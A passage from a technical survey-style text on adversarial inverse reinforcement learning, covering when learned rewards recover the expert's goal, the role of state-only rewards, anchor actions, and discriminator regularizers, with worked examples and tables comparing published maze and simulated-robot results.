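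In the three-state row, the original reward of 1 for entering s3 is not state-only, because in s2 it depends on the action, but one of its shaped versions is state-only. Setting Φ(s3) = −1.11 and Φ = 0 elsewhere gives a reward of 0.111 for every step the agent spends in s3 and 0 everywhere else. When the agent leaves s2 for s3, these future rewards are worth 0.9 × 0.111/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as the original reward. Up to a constant, this is the only shaped version of the original reward that is state-only.

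The table compares four rewards after someone swaps the controls in s1. Each reward explains some expert's behaviour in the old environment and is stored by state and action. The shaped reward comes from the earlier example with Φ(s2) = 5.

| Reward | "Forward" in s1 for ever | "Stay" in s1, then on to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped, Φ(s2) = 5 | 45 | −3.6 |
| log π_E, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.05 | −2.40 |
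| State-only, 0.111 in s3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The state-only reward leads the new agent to the goal, as the original does, because nothing in it refers to the buttons.

However, if the program ends the episode when the agent reaches s3, the agent never collects the 0.111, and no recorded step starts in s3, so nothing trains g there. A state-only g therefore needs the absorbing states of Kostrikov and colleagues in any task that ends when the agent reaches a goal.

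### What the recovery theorem assumes

Fu and colleagues prove that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned one explains the expert's behaviour, then the two differ by a constant. The learned reward then leads to the right policy under any dynamics. In the proof, the learned reward must equal r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some shaping potential Φ. Since the learned reward can't vary with the action, E[Φ(s′)] must be the same for every action in s. The last step is to show that only a constant Φ satisfies this condition.

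For that step, they assume that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. In the three-state row, s1 can reach s1 and s2, and s2 can reach s2 and s3, so all three are linked. The assumption fails for a piece that must move one square sideways or forwards on a chessboard. Every move changes the colour of the piece's square, so no chain of links joins the white squares to the black ones. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 0.9 on every black one changes no decision, because the piece can't choose which colour comes next. If a later version of the game allows waiting, an agent trained on that reward may stay on a white square.

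The result about AIRL itself also assumes deterministic dynamics. The discriminator compares how often expert and learner produce a transition from s to s′ under action a. Both face the same dynamics, so the probability of s′ cancels, and the best f is the same for every state the action might lead to. But under the intended solution, g = r and h = V, f includes γV(s′), which varies between those states when the dynamics are stochastic, so that solution no longer minimizes the discriminator's loss. Fu and colleagues describe f in stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of Q − V, and the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the decomposition approximate.

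Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any learned reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only too. Their proof uses a hub with two side rooms, where returning from one room earns 1 and returning from the other earns −1. A reward for choosing the room instead gives the same behaviour until someone swaps the two doors, after which the agent repeatedly visits the bad room. The proof covers rewards that depend on state and action, but not shaping computed from the next state, which is harmless under any dynamics.

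### The rank condition

In stochastic environments, linked states are not enough. If every action in s leads to the same distribution over next states, E[Φ(s′)] is the same for all actions even when Φ differs between those states. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different condition in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use the matrix P of the expert's transition probabilities between states, averaged over the expert's choice of action. With n states, they require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix, so PΦ = Φ only when Φ is constant. Their derivation takes γ to 1 because γP − I has rank n for any smaller γ.

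In their three-state example, the agent never leaves s1 or s3, and from s2 it goes to each state with probability 1/3. All states are linked through s2, yet the rank is 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the condition necessary and sufficient. Because it can't be checked directly when the dynamics are unknown, they study how often it holds for random dynamics. They draw each row of the transition matrix P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all possible rows of probabilities as equally likely. As the number of states grows, exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and the rest lie close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. However, these random dynamics let every state reach every other in one step, which a maze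 or a robot does not allow. They also extend the analysis to cases where the positions of some obstacles are known.

A more basic problem is that the condition is not necessary. The proof by Fu and colleagues compares the actions available in one state, and averaging over actions discards that comparison. The same three-state matrix, with the same rank, can arise in two ways. If chance picks the next state from s2, the expert's behaviour there reveals nothing about where it wanted to go. If the expert instead has three actions in s2, each leading with certainty to a different state, and chooses them equally often, then Φ must be equal in all three states and the state-only reward is recoverable up to a constant.

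It isn't sufficient either. If actions have no effect, every state-only reward explains every expert, even when the states mix so well that P − I has rank n − 1.

A condition that does work follows from the equation for the learned reward. A potential Φ must be constant if, in every state, its expected next value is the same under all actions. Each pair of actions in a state gives one linear equation for Φ, so this is also a rank condition, but on the differences between the actions' transition probabilities.

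### What happened when the environment changed

Fu and colleagues trained experts on a known reward, hid that reward from the algorithm, learned a new one from demonstrations and then trained a fresh policy on it in a changed environment. They began with small random worlds of 16 states and 4 actions, in which every action taken from state 0 earned a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its reward table depended only on the state, but returned a shaped version when the table also depended on the action.

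The two larger tasks were simulations. In one, a point had to reach a goal through a maze whose opening was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated both tests with AIRL as a baseline. The table gives mean scores under the true reward, over five runs in each paper. The second paper also reports standard deviations.

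| Trained in the changed environment on | Maze | Maze, repeat | Disabled ant | Disabled ant, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only g | −8.82 | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 130.3 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, g with state and action | −31.2 | −19.28 ± 2.03 | −41.4 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| True reward | −8.45 | – | 315.5 | – |

Reusing GAIL's old policy gave −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the ant. In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. On the ant, it reached about 41% of the true reward's score, which was enough to produce a new gait in which the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. The repeat ranks the two versions in the same order on both tasks, but the scores for the version with actions differ a lot between the papers. That would be expected if the method doesn't determine which shaped reward it finds, though the two implementations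 may have differed in other ways.

Fu and colleagues found that the state-only restriction did not help GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories. Its scores stayed near −42 in the maze and −44 on the ant with or without actions as an input. GAN-GCL already did badly at plain imitation, so it had learned little worth transferring.

According to the appendix, AIRL's g was a linear function of its inputs for the simulated robots, while h was a two-layer network. A linear g can represent little shaping of its own, and a reward for running forwards may need only a weight on forward velocity. Linearity may therefore have helped the state-only reward transfer, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the version with actions failed. The published comparison changes only the inputs, so we can't tell from it whether a deep state-only g would have transferred as well.

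*f-IRL* (2020), which learns a state-only reward by matching the expert's state visits, reports a score of 232.5 on the disabled ant, compared with 130.3 for AIRL. The lead is probably smaller than it looks, because the f-IRL score is from its best seed while the AIRL score is an average over five runs. The same table lists −29.9 for GAIL, but Fu and colleagues report that number as the maze score.

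The algorithm that trains the learner also matters. Several later papers reported poor transfer from AIRL with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses fresh data from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic, while rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. They tested three maze changes and two ant changes with five seeds.

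They attribute this to the entropy bonus, which leaves a trace of the old policy in the reward. Their proof assumes an expert who maximized the return without such a bonus, unlike AIRL's own theory. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead emphasizes the instability from reusing old data. Swapping one algorithm for the other changes both the entropy bonus and the reuse of old data, so the experiments don't distinguish between the explanations. The practical advice to learn the reward with PPO holds under either one.

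A state-only g can also make imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1839.8 with an unrestricted one, while the expert scored 1811.2. The drop in score was much smaller on the other three benchmark tasks. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) found little difference between the two kinds of reward with its own, non-adversarial method. From one demonstration, the state-only reward scored 3090 on Hopper and 4675 on the intact ant, compared with 3122 and 4984 for the unrestricted reward. The paper leaves AIRL out of this comparison because AIRL's training was unstable.

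*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) still trains a state-only network, for the same reason as AIRL. It reports a close match with the true reward on a task where that reward is minus the distance to the end point. This task satisfies by design the main assumption that the true reward depends only on the state.

### When the true reward depends on actions

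The fuel, effort and money an agent uses usually depend on its actions rather than its state. According to the 2026 survey, state-only rewards are rarely plausible in economics because utility inherently depends on the action.

In such a case, a state-only g may still fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the error can go unnoticed. Suppose that pressing "forward" in s1 of the three-state row gives a reward of −1, and entering s3 gives a reward of 1 as before. Going to the goal from s1 now has a return of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the expert prefers to stay. A state-only reward of 0.111 in s1, 0 in s2 and 0.111 in s3 explains this behaviour perfectly, including how often a slightly random expert would make each choice. But it wrongly attributes the expert's avoidance of the penalty to a preference for being in s1.

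After the swap, "stay" leads out of s1 without penalty, and going to the goal has the highest true return, 0.9. Under the learned reward, remaining in s1 has a return of 1.11 and leaving has 1.01, so the agent remains. It does this by choosing "forward" at every step, which gives a true reward of −1 each time and a true return of −10. All the theorem's other conditions hold, and the fit to the demonstrations is perfect, so only knowledge of the task could have revealed the mistake.

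Letting g take the action as an input removes this error but brings back the original ambiguity. With deterministic dynamics, g(s, a) can absorb any change to γh(s′) − h(s), because s and a determine s′. The discriminator's loss is then the same for g = r with h = V, for g = log π_E with h = 0 and for everything in between. Including h makes a less shaped g possible, but choosing that g does not lower the loss, so the combination that training finds depends on the initial weights and on how fast each network learns.

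Such a g can still be informative where it was trained. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) used one in games with several agents. In a competitive game, where one agent tries to keep another from a target, the average linear correlation between g and the true rewards was 0.694, against 0.445 for a multi-agent version of GAIL. In a cooperative navigation task, the correlation for g stayed high during training, while GAIL's started high and fell sharply, as one would expect when a discriminator's output approaches 1/2. These comparisons kept the dynamics unchanged and used the returns of whole trajectories. Shaping terms largely cancel in such returns, so a heavily shaped g could also have scored well.

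### Stating an anchor instead

Someone who believes that the reward depends on actions can replace the architectural restriction with an explicit rule that fixes the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Econometricians use this rule, and *Deep PQR* (2020) applies it to neural networks. It assumes a known action a† with r(s, a†) = c(s), where c is a known function, often zero. It argues that this is more realistic than assuming a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, because a firm that sells nothing or stays out of a market usually earns nothing.

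The 2025 paper on classification and regressions generalizes the rule. It fixes an average of the rewards in each state,

Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = c(s),

where the analyst chooses the weights μ. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor, and equal weights fix the plain average. For an anchor, the method takes three steps:

1. Estimate log π_E(a|s) with any classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state.
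2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) − c(s) + γE[Q(s′, a†)] by repeated regression. This Q is the return of taking a once and the anchor ever after, when log π_E − c serves as the reward.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a†) + c(s).

If "stay" is the anchor, with a reward of zero, the earlier expert who goes forward with probability 0.9 has Q-values in s2 of −2.303/(1 − 0.9) = −23.03 for staying and −0.105 for going forward, so the reward for entering the goal is 22.9. It has to be that large because waiting one step loses only about a tenth of it, and this small loss must make going forward nine times as likely as staying. The step from s1 to s2 has a reward of 2.2. If "forward" is the anchor instead, the same expert gets no reward for reaching the goal, only a penalty of about 2.3 for each step of waiting.

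The formula requires a soft-optimal expert with a known discount factor, and it recovers the reward only relative to λ. The data must cover what happens after the anchor, and every action must have positive probability. A nearly deterministic expert causes trouble because small errors in a tiny probability become large errors in its logarithm. The formula does not require deterministic dynamics, linked states or a state-only reward.

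*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares its method with Deep PQR on a synthetic task with 100 seeds. Both methods start from the same policy, estimated by AIRL, and ignore AIRL's reward. With 200 trajectories and a rarely used anchor action, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for the new method and 2.60 for Deep PQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70, and both methods' rewards had a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward. The new method's advantage grew with the number of actions. At 40 actions, its error was below 0.5 and Deep PQR's was above 4, because Deep PQR learns its Q-function only from steps where the expert took the anchor action.

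The anchor's reward was zero in this task, so the experiments measure estimation error, not the effect of a wrong anchor. That effect follows from the equations. If the anchor's true reward is c(s) + e(s), the learned reward is a shaped version of the true one, and its potential at s is the discounted sum of e along the path on which the agent always takes the anchor. An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant, but one that varies by state can build up. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 that persists in one region shifts the potential there by up to 10, and a new agent in a changed environment may treat that region as a goal or as something to avoid.

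## Choosing how strongly to regularize the discriminator

No choice of inputs determines a reward network's output outside the support. Most programs also use a regularizer, a term in the discriminator's loss or a constraint on its weights that makes expert and learner harder to separate. People usually add one to stabilize training, but it also favours some rewards over others that fit the data equally well.

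### One expert point and one learner point

Suppose that a state is a single number x, that all expert data lie at x = 1 and that all learner data lie at x = 0. If f is the discriminator's logit, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−f(1))) + log(1 + e^(f(0))).

The discriminator's loss falls whenever f(1) rises or f(0) drops. Without a regularizer, the logits grow in magnitude as long as training continues, and f can take any shape between the two points.

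Now suppose that f may change by at most 1 per unit of x, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Then f(1) can exceed f(0) by at most 1, and the loss is smallest when f(1) = 0.5 and f(0) = −0.5, which gives D = 0.62 at x = 1 and D = 0.38 at x = 0. Between these points f must be a straight line, because it can rise by 1 only if its slope is 1 the whole way. The slope limit, not the data, therefore determines the size of the reward and its shape between learner and expert.

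At x = 3, however, f can still take any value from −1.5 to 2.5. The table shows three rewards that have the same loss and satisfy the same limit.

| Reward | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 3 | Apparent goal of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | the largest possible x |
| Levels off | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | an x of at least 1 |
| Peaks at the expert | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | an x of exactly 1 |

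An agent that can reach x = 3 would go there under the first reward and avoid it under the third. Making the limit stricter shrinks all three rewards in proportion but doesn't rule any of them out. With a limit of L, the logits are ±L/2 and the range at x = 3 is −1.5L to 2.5L. The limit therefore bounds the possible rewards, and which one is learned depends on the network's architecture and training. A linear network, for example, can only produce the reward that keeps rising.

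### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty limits the slope approximately, by adding

λ E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)²]

to the loss. Here ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of f, k is the target steepness, usually 0 or 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty (not the entropy weight of earlier sections). The point x̂ is usually a random blend of an expert step and a learner step.

In the example, k = 1 and λ = 1 give a slope of 1.18, slightly above the target. A stronger penalty brings the slope closer to 1. With k = 0, the penalty strength instead determines the size of the reward. The logits are ±0.78 for λ = 0.1, ±0.12 for λ = 1 and ±0.01 for λ = 10. At λ = 10, the differences in reward are so small that a new agent with an ordinary-sized entropy bonus would act almost at random.

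With a target of k = 1, the penalty can give the final reward slopes that correspond to no difference between expert and learner. Once the learner matches the expert, the logistic loss is smallest for a flat discriminator, but the penalty is λ wherever f is flat and zero wherever f has a slope of 1, in any direction. A one-sided penalty, which applies only to slopes above k, doesn't have this problem. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) found that both versions gave similar results, but it compared the policies' returns, not the learned rewards.

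The penalty also constrains f only at the points the program samples. Blends of the two points lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty does not constrain f at x = 3, and even the range from −1.5 to 2.5 no longer holds. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, apply the penalty only at expert steps, with k = 0, and report that including the learner's steps worsened performance. Under this version, any f in the example that is flat at x = 1 incurs no penalty, however large f(1) is. On real data, this version favours rewards that are nearly flat around the demonstrations.

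The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to the logit or to the probability D. Blondé and colleagues and Peng and colleagues write the penalty in terms of D, while *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses the logit. In the example, a slope limit of 1 on D has no effect, because D can rise from 0 to 1 between the two points without exceeding the limit, which makes the logits infinite. Two programs with the same k and λ may therefore restrain the reward very differently.

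A slope also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the expert's steps differ from the learner's by 1 metre in position and 10 degrees in a joint angle. Under a slope limit on the logit, 99% of the reward difference between them comes from the angle. If the angle is measured in radians instead, the same 10 degrees become 0.17, and the angle's share falls to 3%. A new agent trained on this reward might therefore prioritize its posture or its position depending on the units.

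Programs often normalize each input to a standard deviation of 1, which removes the arbitrary units but requires choosing which data to compute the standard deviation from. Orsini and colleagues tried both the demonstrations and the learner's own steps so far. If the demonstrations are used, an input that the expert barely varied is multiplied by a very large factor, so small deviations in it dominate the reward. In their experiments, normalization could help or hurt a great deal, and on some tasks its effect depended strongly on the regularizer.

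### Limits on the weights and on the data

Spectral normalization limits the network's slope by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, so that no layer can amplify a difference between two inputs. With common activation functions such as ReLU, the whole network then has a slope of at most 1, even far from any data. Of the methods discussed here, only spectral normalization guarantees that the output at x = 3 lies between −1.5 and 2.5, but it does not determine where in that range the output will be.

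*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) builds its reward from the mismatch between a trained network and a fixed one, and its theory requires that mismatch to be 1-Lipschitz. The paper therefore works out how the slopes of the two networks combine with that of the function comparing them.

Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every training step. This favours a small reward that changes slowly, but the exact shape depends on how the architecture turns weights into outputs. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero during training. This favours a reward that draws on many inputs, since the discriminator can't rely on any single one. Blondé and colleagues point out that both methods also limit the slope indirectly. According to a result they cite, dropout at rate q multiplies a layer's maximum slope by 1 − q, so a rate of 75% reduces it to a quarter.

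Mixup, an idea from image classification, trains the discriminator only on blends of expert and learner steps, with labels blended in the same proportion. In the example, the best discriminator is then D(x) = x between 0 and 1. Its logit is steepest near the two data points, whereas a slope limit would have kept the slope there moderate.

Two further regularizers change only the loss. An entropy bonus on the discriminator's output pulls D towards 1/2. PUGAIL, a positive-unlabelled version of GAIL, assumes that a share η of the learner's steps is already as good as the expert's. Its best discriminator is

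D = ηρ_E/ρ_π

as long as that is below 1, where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and learner's visits. With η = 0.7, a value that worked well for Orsini and colleagues, D is 0.7 at a perfect match. The logit is then 0.85 instead of 0 at every step, so without absorbing states it again rewards an agent for prolonging episodes.

A program can also penalize the size of the reward, as IQ-Learn and LS-IQ do with a quadratic penalty. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses a general version, in which α is the strength of the penalty and ω is the share of it that falls on expert data. Setting the gradient of its loss to zero gives

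r = (1/α) × (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ωρ_E + (1 − ω)ρ_π).

With ω = 1, this is the χ² reward, which is unbounded below where only the learner visits. Any ω strictly between 0 and 1 keeps the reward between −1/(α(1 − ω)) and 1/(αω). The paper uses the penalty to derive a sharp bound on the reward error. But the reward that minimizes this loss is zero wherever the expert and learner visit equally often, so estimating it accurately is different from recovering the expert's goal.

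### The information bottleneck

Peng and colleagues limit how much information about a state reaches the discriminator. Their variational discriminator bottleneck first passes the state x through an encoder, a network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. The program draws a random code z from this distribution, and a single linear layer classifies z as expert or learner. During training, the encoder has to satisfy

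E[KL(E(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))] ≤ I_c,

where E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for x, N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian and KL is a measure of the difference between them. The average runs over expert and learner states in equal parts. The left-hand side is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x. Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes one bit, so a smaller budget I_c forces their codes to overlap. The program raises the weight β of the constraint when the encoder exceeds the budget and lowers it when there is room to spare. To compute the reward, it uses the mean code without the noise.

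The bottleneck favours rewards that draw few distinctions between states, while a gradient penalty favours rewards that change gradually. An encoder with a tight information limit could still give one code to all x below 0.5 and another to all x above it, and the reward would jump at 0.5.

The next table applies several regularizers to the two-point example. The mixup and entropy bonus settings are those that worked best for Orsini and colleagues, and the two budgets are from the maze experiments of Peng and colleagues. The bottleneck calculation assumes a code with one number and the same variance for both points.

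| Regularizer | Setting | Logits at x = 1 and x = 0 | Limits at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | grow without limit | none |
| Strict slope limit | 1 | ±0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| Gradient penalty, k = 1 | λ = 1 | ±0.59 | none |
| Gradient penalty, k = 0 | λ = 1 | ±0.12 | none |
| Mixup | α = 1 | grow without limit | none |
| Entropy bonus | weight 0.03 | ±33 | none |
| Bottleneck | I_c = 0.5 | ±3.4 | none |
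| Bottleneck | I_c = 0.05 | ±0.21 | none |

The strength of regularization also matters for imitation. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy single motion-capture clips, with a bottleneck budget of 0.5. With β fixed at a small value, performance dropped to GAIL's level. A large fixed β sped up learning at first but led to a worse final policy. Adjusting β to hold the budget worked best. On a dance clip, this kept the discriminator's accuracy at around 80%, whereas GAIL's discriminator soon told expert and learner apart almost perfectly. The average joint error on that clip was 1.31 radians for GAIL, 0.80 with a gradient penalty, 0.40 with the bottleneck and 0.15 with both, over three seeds.

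### Smoothness penalties written by hand

None of these regularizers refers to the task. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), an early method for training neural networks as cost functions for robots, added two penalties that do express a view of what a reward should look like. In terms of rewards, the first penalizes

[(r_{t+1} − r_t) − (r_t − r_{t−1})]²

along each trajectory, so it favours rewards that change at a steady rate. The second is for tasks in which the robot has to reach a goal, and it penalizes rewards that move in the wrong direction over the course of a demonstration.

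Both penalties make it explicit that the demonstrations don't determine the reward and that the designer has to choose. Someone who knows the task can also check that choice, whereas it is much harder to tell what a weight decay of 10 implies about the task. Steady progress towards a goal, for example, is a reasonable assumption for a robot placing a plate in a rack, but not for one that patrols a building, where a good expert may earn the same reward at every step.

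### Transfer to mirrored mazes

Peng and colleagues also tested whether regularized rewards still work after the environment changes. An expert learned to move a point from the bottom of a maze to a target at the top. Peng and colleagues inferred a reward from the expert's demonstrations, then used it to train a new policy in a left-right mirror image of the maze. The C-maze, from Fu and colleagues, has one internal wall, and the larger S-maze has two. The gradient penalty had a weight of 0.1 in the C-maze and 0.01 in the S-maze. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return under the true reward over five runs.

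| Reward learned with | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL, bottleneck network with β = 0 | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL, bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL, bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| GAIL, bottleneck | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
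| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

On the C-maze, the gradient penalty alone raised AIRL's mean from −15.3 to −9.14 and cut the standard deviation from 7.8 to 0.4. Adding the bottleneck made no further difference. Plain AIRL learned a reward that transferred in some runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in the randomness of training.

On the S-maze, the gradient penalty alone did not improve AIRL. The bottleneck alone gave a mean return of 74.0 with a standard deviation of 38.7, so a single training run could have produced a useful reward or a poor one. With both, the standard deviation fell to 5.6 and the mean return exceeded the expert's by an amount within the noise.

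A small standard deviation can mean that a method failed in the same way every time, as AIRL did on the S-maze, where its standard deviation was 0.1. The spread also combines variation from learning the reward with variation from training a new policy on it. Rewards that differ by a constant or by harmless shaping would give the same return, so even a spread of zero would not show that the runs had learned the same reward.

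The row with β = 0 is a control that keeps the encoder and its random codes but removes the limit on information. Peng and colleagues conclude from it that the noise alone can't account for the improvement. The C-maze results support this, because the limit raised the mean by 15.5, with a standard error of about 3.4. On the S-maze the difference is 11.7 with a standard error of about 23, so five runs are too few to show that the limit helped. Most of the gain over plain AIRL there had already appeared with β = 0, and could have come from the altered architecture or the random codes.

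The bottleneck does not make every discriminator transferable. It made GAIL's, which isn't meant as a lasting reward, much worse on the C-maze.

The mazes also suit a regularizer that favours gentle slopes, because their stated true reward changes gradually. That reward is minus the distance to the target, with a tiny penalty on actions, and the distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement. (The S-maze scores must include some other term, because this formula can't give a positive return.) A task in which the reward changes abruptly would be a harder test.

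### Is a smooth reward necessary?

Blondé and colleagues make the strongest claim for gradient penalties, calling a Lipschitz reward a "sine qua non" of off-policy adversarial imitation, which reuses the learner's old steps. Without the penalty, their agents earned almost no reward on most of the simulated robots. Spectral normalization helped slightly and randomly softening the expert labels helped more, but agents with both still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, the agents reached near-expert returns. Each experiment used 5 base seeds and 16 parallel workers, and ran for 12 or 48 hours.

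In Blondé and colleagues' explanation, a discriminator that memorizes the demonstrations produces narrow peaks in the reward. An off-policy learner estimates Q partly from its own earlier estimates, so a peak in the reward can become a peak in Q, and the policy then moves toward it. When they trained agents on-policy, with only fresh data, the agents reached peak performance without the penalty. They reached that level sooner than with the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, but later on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid.

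They also give a theorem. If the reward's slope is at most δ, the theorem bounds the slope of Q by

δ/√(1 − γ²C),

where C depends on how sharply the dynamics and the policy react to their inputs. The formula can't be right as it stands, because the proof replaces the squared length of a sum of vectors with the sum of their squared lengths, which is too small when the vectors point the same way. Take a one-dimensional state that never changes, a constant policy and a reward of δ times the state. Then C = 1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 7.1δ. But the agent collects the same reward for ever, so the slope of Q is δ/(1 − 0.99) = 100δ. A smooth reward can still keep Q smooth under suitable conditions, but with a far weaker guarantee.

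Orsini and colleagues tested whether regularization is necessary on a much larger scale. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks and compared seven regularizers: gradient penalty, spectral normalization, mixup, dropout, weight decay, entropy bonus and PUGAIL. They randomly varied more than 40 other settings so that no regularizer's result depended on a single configuration. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the policy's score, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 13 random configurations.

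Spectral normalization did best overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay did about equally well, slightly behind it. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), a well-tuned agent needed no regularizer. Regularization helped more on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, and it helped most when the demonstrations came from people. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, PUGAIL beat spectral normalization.

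In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the best methods in this comparison all limit the slope, either directly or, like dropout and weight decay, as a side effect. That is a fair account of those methods, but it doesn't explain the good results without any regularizer. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate had the same effect as a regularizer in those runs. The two studies also disagree about spectral normalization, which was the best method in one and inadequate by itself in the other. Blondé and colleagues limit their claim to their "computational setting", and the comparison suggests that this qualification is essential, because whether the penalty is necessary may depend on the learning rates, network sizes and time limits.

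The 2021 study also varied the choices discussed earlier. With absorbing states, the logit was the best readout formula for demonstrations by trained agents, while −log(1 − D) was best for human ones. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better on tasks where surviving longer counts as doing better, as expected from survival bias. State-only discriminators scored almost as well as those that also saw actions. AIRL's shaping term made little difference, and including log π in the discriminator hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic. Orsini and colleagues note that AIRL introduced both to make rewards transferable, which the study's scores don't measure.

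Both studies scored policies by the environment's reward, and neither examined the reward the discriminator learned. Different rewards can get the same score. For example, if a wall keeps the agent from going past x = 1, all three rewards in the first table lead to the same policy. Dropout and spectral normalization may therefore be equally good for imitation but produce different rewards. These results can help someone choose a regularizer if they only want a policy, but they don't settle the choice for someone who wants to keep the reward.

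### Sharp boundaries and shifting rewards

A smooth reward is wrong for some tasks. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains simulated traffic and tests gradient penalties, with a weight of 1, on two methods. PS-GAIL, an existing method with a single discriminator for all the interactions around a vehicle, improved modestly. DecompGAIL, which separates the interactions, became less realistic overall, even though the vehicles' movements by themselves improved slightly. The paper attributes the decline in realism to collisions and leaving the road, where a small change in position makes a large difference. For example, if the reward's slope is limited to 1 per metre, the reward for a car one centimetre from another can be at most 0.01 higher than for a car that has just hit it. The experiment again measured behaviour rather than the reward itself, but it gives a reason to choose the regularizer according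 to the reward one expects.

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained AMP, an adversarial method for imitating motion, on a task in which the expert reaches a target through an L-shaped maze. To examine the learned reward directly, they plotted the discriminator's output around a fixed state at different stages of training. The output was rough, and it kept changing as the learner moved, because the discriminator lowers its output wherever the learner is. Their listed settings for AMP include a gradient penalty with a weight of 5, so a penalty of that strength did not guarantee a smooth or stable reward.

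In a second test, they trained a humanoid to walk with AMP, froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the frozen policy still varied widely. The reward function obtained by saving the discriminator at the end of training therefore depends on when training stops.

Diwan and colleagues propose learning the reward before the policy, from expert data alone. They add Gaussian noise of various sizes to the expert's steps, train a network to estimate how close a noisy step is to the original data, and use that estimate as the reward. The learner doesn't affect the reward, and the noise gives the network training data in places the expert never went. With a single expert point at x = 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, the network's target is −(x − 1)²/(2σ²) up to a constant, which is highest at x = 1. The method therefore breaks the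 tie at x = 3 by assuming that the expert wanted to be exactly where it was.

Its policies were about as good as AMP's but usually varied more between runs. In every task of the main comparison except the spinning kick, five of the six, the standard deviation of the pose error over five seeds was larger than AMP's. For walking, it was 0.15 metres, compared with AMP's 0.07. A reward that stays fixed during training can therefore still produce variable policies, which is another reason not to treat the spread of returns in the maze experiments as a direct measure of how much the rewards differed. The L-shaped maze also has no true reward to compare with, so it can't show which method came closer to the expert's goal.

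## Setting the initial weights, learning rate and stopping time

Even with a regularizer, many reward networks have the same loss, and a training run returns only one of them. Gradient descent starts from initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the experimenter chooses when to stop. The initial weights, learning rate and stopping time are not part of the loss, but they all act as implicit tie-breaks between networks with the same loss.

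### Two features that rise together

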